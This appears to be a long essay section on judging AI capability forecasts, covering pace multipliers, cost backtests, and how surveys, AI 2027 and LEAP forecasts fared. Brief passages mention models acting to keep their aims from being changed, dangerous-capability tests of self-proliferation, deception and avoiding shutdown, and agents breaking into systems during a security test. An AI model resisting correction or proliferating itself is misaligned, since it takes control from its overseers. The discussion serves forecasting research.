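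This is a reasonable repair, but the surviving futures are ones the model rated unlikely, and they may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. The team also looked for flaws in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The surprise may also be smaller than it looks, because METR's estimate of the total speed-up was very uncertain and nobody had named this comparison as a test in August. Someone who checks 25 quantities should expect about one result that even a perfectly good model gave only a 4% chance.

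### The pace multiplier

A detailed scenario allows a simpler check, which is to divide the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. The result is called the pace multiplier. If a score was predicted to rise from 40 to 60 in 12 months but took 16 months, the pace multiplier is 12 / 16 = 0.75.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) both grade a scenario and update it. Their method is to write a concrete scenario, later measure how fast events have followed it, and stretch or shrink the remaining timeline to match. If events move at 0.75 times the scenario's pace, something it placed 36 months after the start would happen after 48 months. This calculation assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to reduce the pace, so they moved their adjusted dates even later.

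A single multiplier can hide a change of speed. In the example above, the forecaster expected each half of the rise to take six months. If the first half took 12 months and the second took four, the average pace is still 0.75 times the forecast, but the current pace is 1.5 times. Someone who used the average to push back the remaining dates would move them in the wrong direction, because progress is now faster than forecast.

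An average pace can also hide differences between abilities. Suppose an agent needs both skill and persistence for a job, and the forecast allowed 12 months for each. If skill advances 1.5 times as fast as forecast and persistence half as fast, the average matches the forecast, but the agent will need 24 months because persistence takes that long. Progress against the *AI 2027* scenario was similarly uneven. Most of its measurable predictions were behind schedule in mid-2026, but by November Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of schedule.

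The average depends on how the grader groups the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concerned computing power. Counting each prediction once put progress at 75% to 84% of the predicted pace, while averaging by category put it at 58% to 66%. The result also depends on which version of the forecast curve the grader uses. Coding time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace on one version and 0.66 times on another, which was published with an error. A forecaster should therefore commit to a curve and a set of weights when she publishes.

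Overestimating the starting point can make progress look slower than it was. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI speeds up programmers by a factor of 1.5, and predicts a factor of 2.0 a year later. A better study then shows that the true figures were 1.2 at the start and 1.5 after a year. If she compares the new figure with her original estimate, she will see no progress, although the speed-up grew from 1.2 to 1.5. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog makes this point about the project's own grade for coding uplift, which it calls "arguably" too harsh.

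Finally, a scenario may not follow its author's median forecast. In a later note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Such a gap is normal when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If a scenario reaches a milestone after 24 months, its author's median is 36 months, and the milestone arrives at 36 months, the multiplier is 0.67 because the scenario was too fast, even though the median was exactly right.

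### Backtests on technology costs

A backtest measures how well a forecasting method would have done in the past, using only what was known at the time. AI capabilities have a short history, so the most thorough backtests are of forecasts about other technologies.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Their method takes the average yearly percentage change over a short window and assumes it will continue. They work with logarithms of cost, so a constant percentage change is a straight line. Using windows of five yearly changes, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compared them with the actual costs.

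If costs follow such a trend with random shocks that never fade, the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead is

K² × (t + t² / m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the window. The t comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The t² / m comes from having measured the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. The table gives the typical error (the square root) as a multiple of K.

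| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The actual errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, and shrank as the window got longer. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added one number to allow for this and got a good match at all distances. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the backtest is stronger evidence for how errors grow than for their overall size.

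This gives us a rough check on AI forecasts. METR's time-horizon record covers about seven years. If time horizons behave like these costs, the uncertainty, measured in doublings, should be about 2.7 times as wide five years ahead as one year ahead. A forecaster who draws a band of constant width around her trend line is too confident about the later years. We don't know whether AI progress behaves like the cost of solar panels, especially if AI is now speeding up its own development.

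### Models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested trend models against experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts of 2019 costs, made from various earlier years and at most ten years ahead, with the real costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

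The median of the four models was closer to the observed cost than the experts' median in five of the six cases. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the observed cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Overconfidence is probably part of the reason, since experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030.

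Both groups expected too little progress, with medians above the real cost in five cases out of six. Chance alone could produce such a lopsided result, since six fair coins land with at least five on the same side 22% of the time. The six results also weren't independent, because the same climate policies affected most of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Experts can also expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

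Experts may do better when they rate a technology's features than when they make the forecast directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised. Their ratings are then converted into rates of cost reduction seen in similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. By analogy, instead of naming a year when AI could acquire persistent goals, a panel might do better to judge why today's agents lose their objectives and how hard each cause would be to remove.

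### How backtests flatter a method

The most common fault is leakage, when a test uses information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) does this openly. An experience curve predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced. To test the link between production and cost, the paper's backtests on 51 products deliberately used the actual future production figures, which no forecaster would have had. Even so, the curve did only about as well as a plain time trend. A backtest of a compute-based AI forecast has the same problem if it uses the computing power that companies later bought.

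Leakage can be harder to see. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through that record could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the remaining technologies, so the findings did not depend on a few of them, but this check doesn't show how the method would have done on the ones they excluded. Language models introduce a newer form of leakage, because a model asked to forecast events of 2025 may have been trained on text about them.

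Testing a forecasting method on famous cases is similarly misleading. Suppose 100 technologies all improve quickly for ten years, after which 30 continue and 70 stall. People mostly remember the 30. A researcher who tests trend extrapolation on those will find that it always works, although it worked for only 30% of the full set. It is safer to use a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* uses *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies, and judges the magazine's forecasts poor.

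A backtest also needs a simple baseline for comparison, because a small error may only mean that the question was easy. The usual baselines are "nothing changes" and "the recent trend continues". *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that the experience curve predicted best, with the plain time trend close behind. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* tests its more elaborate model against simple growth curves, and includes technologies such as mobile phones whose spread is largely complete. The best model can vary from case to case. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* tried 72 versions of its model and found none that was best everywhere, so it combined them and checked the combination on held-back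 data from 2017 to 2022.

Researchers who fit a persistence trend to older models and check it on the newest ones also need a rival forecast to compare it with, such as one that assumes last year's improvement will repeat. They would also have to test the older models with the prompts and software available at the time, because a 2026 scaffold could make a 2025 model look more persistent than any tester would have found it in 2025.

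### A checklist for forecasts of persistent goals

1. Which capacity does the forecast cover? Evidence about staying on task says little about whether a system will resist changes to its aims.
2. Who will run the test, who will judge it, and what happens if nobody has run it by the deadline?
3. Does the forecast give probabilities for several dates, including one within the next year, and a chance that the capacity never arrives? Nobody can score a lone median of 2031 for years.
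4. What does it assume about regulation and pauses? If the assumption fails, the forecast is void, not wrong.
5. Has the forecaster kept every earlier version, and on how many unrelated questions has she been scored?
6. Has the method predicted newer models' results from older ones, and did it beat a simple trend?
7. Does the range widen with distance?
8. What result within a year would count against it?

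A forecaster who can't answer the last question hasn't said much about the near future. Suppose, with invented figures, that the earlier example describes December 2026: the best agent stays on task in 80% of one-day runs, and so in 21% of week-long ones, and the failure rate halves every six months. An answer might then be that the best agent should stay on task in 0.8^(7/4), or 68%, of week-long runs by December 2027. If the rate halves only once in the year, the figure will be 46%.

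Suppose a tester then does 20 week-long runs and the agent stays on task in nine. That result is about nine times as likely if the rate has halved once as if it has halved twice, as the forecaster's trend predicts. A reader who started with even odds should now give her trend about a 10% chance, a year before anyone could check her final date. Fourteen successes would have been strong evidence in her favour.

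To test a forecast that models will regularly act to keep their aims from being changed, researchers can measure how often each new model does so on the same test without being told to. If the forecaster expects the rate to rise from 10% to 20% over the year and it instead falls to 5% for models from several companies, that counts against the forecast. A single new incident wouldn't support it, because one was already on record in 2024.

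## How past capability forecasts have fared

Until about 2012, most people who predicted a date for human-level AI chose one that was too early. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Over the same years, some prominent researchers and company leaders have expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it has.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first won a match against the reigning champion in 1997, so chess took almost four times as long as they expected. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial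 intelligence within a generation.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations per second. From that figure and the trend in hardware, he expected human-level machines by 2010. By the end of the 1990s he had moved the date to 2040. His hardware forecast was sound, since supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had software that could give them human-level intelligence.

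In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 placed it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. The pair also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts', but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Hardly any of the early predictions included a probability, so we can't score them for calibration.

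### Researcher surveys and Steinhardt's benchmarks

Respondents to AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, gave AI a 50% chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots were writing passable ones by the end of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers about similar milestones. Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several of them by 2028, including downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help.

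That last milestone, which the researchers gave a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, probably came early. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2, where 1 is the level of human experts. The error is small, because a 50% chance by 2028 still allows a substantial chance of arrival by 2025. The researchers' revised forecasts are better evidence that progress surprised them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

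Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the first well-known set of benchmark forecasts in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. The best model at the time scored 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. In June 2022, a Google model scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

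The forecasts for his other three tests missed by less. Forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the best model scored 68%. They were two points too low on recognising actions in video. The only forecast that was too high was for the fourth test, which measures whether an image classifier still works when somebody deliberately alters the images to fool it. Forecasters expected 70%, and the best model reached 67%.

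Steinhardt entered his own forecasts the following year and compared them with the others in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Metaculus ranked first, and Steinhardt was a close second. AI experts did better than superforecasters. The Hypermind group, which had again underestimated performance on MMLU, ranked last.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts and superforecasters in that comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

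| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the experts' advantage is much smaller than the ratio of about 65 to 1 they would have if the outcomes were unrelated and the ratios could be multiplied. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

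Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

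Individually, participants did not beat two simple formulas, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the trend formula still did at least as well.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

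Participants in the tournament may not have followed AI closely enough. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of forecasters who followed it very closely. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

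| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
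| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group forecast benchmark scores well, except for a large miss on Cybench, where some respondents had ignored the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. The forecast for the programming benchmark was too high, partly because respondents expected developers to train specifically for it.

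Forecasters were lucky on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on the benchmark, while the survey was open. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

Even these respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Some of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But respondents also underestimated growth, typically assuming that revenue would double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

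Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench but only 58% of those for revenue, so respondents were overconfident about revenue as well as forecasting it too low. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

### LEAP's first results

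The LEAP panel began in mid-2025, so only its shortest-term forecasts can be checked so far. Todd, who is a member, compared several of them with events in October 2026.

Before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey in May, Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon. Todd had predicted six hours by December, and that forecast still looked about right in October.

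The panel also underestimated revenue and the use of AI at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

GPT-5.2 beat the experts' 2026 forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro a year early, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. Some on the panel were less cautious, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

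Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some of the jump from 40% to 94% may come from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of its problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If half of those errors had made the listed answer wrong, a perfect model would have lost about a fifth of the marks on the old version. A forecaster in 2025 couldn't have known that the test would change, and a strict judge might void the question.

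### A famous open problem

The largest forecasting error on record concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

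Other groups gave earlier dates, but these were still far too late. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median forecast among the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected it, and said so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

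If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median forecast of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026, and LEAP's figure implies about 6%. Events that unlikely do happen, but the same forecasters also underestimated AI on nearly every other test of mathematics.

The questions also have different resolution criteria. Metaculus requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so Metaculus' question could stay open that long. Some of the gap between Metaculus' date and September 2026 therefore comes from its resolution criteria.

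### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 421-person survey, so her later errors are instructive. On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance each of less than 15 hours and more than 40.

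Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. That release alone covered 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings between 5 hours and 24. In early March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

Nobody has shown that her number was wrong, though. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was half her median and very imprecise. She was persuaded partly by the model's results on the underlying tasks. Of the 19 that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, her question may never get a precise answer.

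### *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario made unusually many checkable predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in August Lifland and colleagues raised this to between 70% and 90%. The single predictions varied widely:

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
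| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |

The scenario also correctly predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. It wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. It also predicted that the leading AI company would have secured itself against criminal hacking groups by then, but the authors don't think that Anthropic or OpenAI had. They were most wrong about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the poll they had chosen.

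Progress may have sped up less between the two grades than the figures suggest, because the grades cover different lists of predictions. The authors dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the August grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a third grade by an outside reader, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is one month late over about six months, or 83% of the predicted pace, but the early predictions were the easiest to verify.

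The authors' forecasts for later milestones have changed considerably. They moved to later dates during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had since moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and after seeing Opus 4.6 he had cut the 80% horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027.

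In November, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

New evidence should move a forecast, so large revisions are not a fault in themselves. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next quarter should name it now. The group moved its forecast earlier three times in one year, which suggests that it was still learning too slowly from the evidence. However, its revisions towards later dates the year before make a lasting bias less likely.

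### Forecasts of dangerous capacities

Few people have forecast when AI will acquire the capacities that would make it dangerous. The closest attempt accompanied *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (getting resources and setting up copies of themselves elsewhere) and self-reasoning (reasoning about themselves and altering their own setup). Professional forecasters from the Swift Centre predicted when models would do well on these tests, and their median dates fell between 2025 and 2029.

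The forecast dates for hacking look reasonable or slightly late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, though that was not one of the original tasks. Scoring the forecasts for self-proliferation and self-reasoning properly would require running the newest models on the same tests, and the last of the forecast dates is still three years away.

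The 421-person survey included questions about the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium in 2025, and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, which covers avoiding shutdown and self-improvement. They gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

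Three questions are too few for the score to be very informative, but respondents' reasons are useful. On weapons, many concentrated on the harder of two ways to meet OpenAI's definition, because they thought a model would need to invent a truly new threat. Epoch AI notes that a model could also meet the definition by helping people with basic training, which respondents had judged unlikely.

Specialists also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated when models would reach worrying abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. They expected this kind of ability around 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy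 of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched such a team within months.

The median expert had also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained such abilities. Taken literally, these answers implied that the risk rose fivefold when o3 passed the test.

A later experiment casts doubt on that step. Researchers gave some people a language model and others only the internet, then set them three core laboratory tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 27% of people with a model would succeed, compared with 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5% and 7%. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. The experiment used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much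 models from late 2026 would help.

Biology experts predicted that models would pass a difficult test years later than the models actually did. These experts and other forecasters then greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

### Predictions that came too early

The best-known forecast to overestimate AI progress came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still have too few.

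Hinton made claims about how well software would read scans and whether hospitals would still need radiologists. The headcount settles only the claim about needing radiologists. Software could have matched them at reading many kinds of scan even as demand kept growing for scans and for people to take responsibility for them.

The same scorecard lists three predictions by company leaders as misses, all with a deadline in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human. Todd is kinder to such predictions, suggesting that anyone who had interpreted the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well over the past year and a half.

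Economic forecasts have had mixed results. Todd and most LEAP panellists correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people take so long to review the code. Outside forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, but *The Wire* also links to a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below the company's own earlier projections.

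### Who chose the questions

Only one of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 came true, which suggests that people overestimate AI. Todd's review suggests that almost everyone underestimates it. Both can be correct about the forecasts they cover, because they select them differently. The Ledger says that it looks for the "loudest" predictions, and people usually get attention by predicting that something extreme will happen soon. Todd's review relies on surveys, whose organisers tend to ask about benchmarks and revenue because those questions have clear answers.

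Graders can also disagree about the same event. The Ledger marks Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* made a similar forecast, that coding AIs of 2025 would work more like employees than assistants. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate because Claude Code had passed $500 million in annualised revenue by September 2025. A grader who required companies to employ AI agents as staff would have decided differently.

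Questions without an answer yet are another source of bias. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus in 2019, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) could use only the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. When questions ask for the date of an event, those about events that happen early are answered first. Suppose 20 forecasters each predict a different milestone for 2030, and ten arrive in 2026 and ten in 2034. A 2027 review of settled forecasts would include only the ten milestones that arrived four years early and omit the ten that will arrive four years late.

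This affects the Millennium problem and every benchmark that models mastered earlier than forecast. It doesn't affect forecasts of a figure on a fixed date, such as the end of 2025, because they can be checked on that date whether the figure is high or low. Those forecasts were still mostly too low, by small amounts on benchmarks and by a factor of two on revenue. They are better evidence of underestimation than any list of milestones that have already happened.

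### Why forecasters went wrong

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow partly because he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate of AI progress and the faster rate that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. The time-horizon forecasts support this explanation. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. If it doubled every seven months, as it had over the long run, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is what LEAP's median expert predicted. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six hours.

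Cotra's forecast fits the same pattern. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the old trend reaches about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and the faster trend reaches about 48. Her median of 24 hours was much closer to the old trend, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours was still below the faster one.

The newest trend is not always reliable. After o3's sudden jump, people overestimated progress on both SWE-bench and FrontierMath. A faster trend deserves more weight once it has held across several models from different companies, as the faster rise in time horizons had by early 2026.

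Todd's second explanation is that people misread percentages. On a hard benchmark, moving from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, because the odds of solving a problem roughly double in both cases. We can test this on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise in percentage points would have given a forecast of 70% for September 2026, while extending the growth in the odds would have given 91%. The actual score was 94%.

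That result depends on the starting point. If we start from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 later in December 2024, the odds method gives only 55% for September 2026, hardly better than the 53% we get using percentage points. The correction of the test in June 2026 makes the comparison even less clear. Misreading the scale explains why people expect too little when scores are low, but it matters less once a model can solve a quarter of the problems.

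Neither explanation covers the open problems in mathematics, where forecasters had no score to extrapolate. Todd, and presumably many AI researchers, had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but the gap turned out to be narrow. Erdil's warning about tasks that AI can't yet do at all applies here.

A forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still miss the date by years if she misjudges the threshold it must reach. Such mistakes have made forecasts both too early and too late. Moravec set his threshold too low when he assumed that a brain's worth of computing power would be nearly enough for human-level AI, and his date passed without it. Hinton's was also too low if he thought that reading scans was most of a radiologist's job. Kokotajlo came to believe that he had set his too high when he required a three-year time horizon for the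 Automated Coder.

The last explanation is that people confuse what AI can do with how people use it. This fits the cases of the radiologists, the beginners in the laboratory and the unfinished software, where results depended on hospital staffing, practical skill and human review as well as on the model's capability. It doesn't fit revenue, which also depends on use but which forecasters underestimated. People can evidently buy AI services quickly even when reorganising their work around them takes much longer.

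Forecasts for mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue may all have been too low just because forecasters were slow to accept that progress had sped up in 2024. Since these misses could share one cause, counting them separately overstates the evidence for a permanent bias.

### Whether the record applies to persistent goals

The week-on-task criterion (seven days, in 80% of runs) resembles the questions on which forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, in that it concerns what a system can do, a tester can score it, and developers are training models for long runs. Steinhardt's results give a reason to doubt the comparison, because the criterion also requires the agent to withstand planned distractions, and resistance to interference was the one ability that advanced more slowly than his forecasters expected.

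A forecaster can adjust for the track record of past forecasts without assuming that it will repeat. In the earlier invented example, an expert panel gave the criterion a 20% chance by the end of 2029 and 45% by the end of 2032, which are three and six years away. If the panel expects everything to take twice as long as it will, the chance by the end of 2029 is actually 45%. If the forecaster thinks the panel is equally likely to have this bias or none, her estimate for 2029 should be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 45%, or about 33%.

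The panel had a weight of 0.3, so the combined forecast before her final adjustment rises from 44% to 48%. If the time-horizon forecast already uses the faster trend, she should leave it unchanged, because adjusting it would correct the same mistake twice.

Past forecasts are less useful for predicting when AI systems might develop goals that extend beyond their task or that they act to protect. Asking the people who forecast benchmarks best may not solve this problem. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including AI, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did.

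Of the forecasts that have come due, the one about OpenAI's autonomy level is the most closely related to resisting change. The median respondent thought the level would probably rise, and it did. But the level covers self-improvement as well as avoiding shutdown, and it describes what a model can do, so a model could reach it without ever trying to keep a goal.
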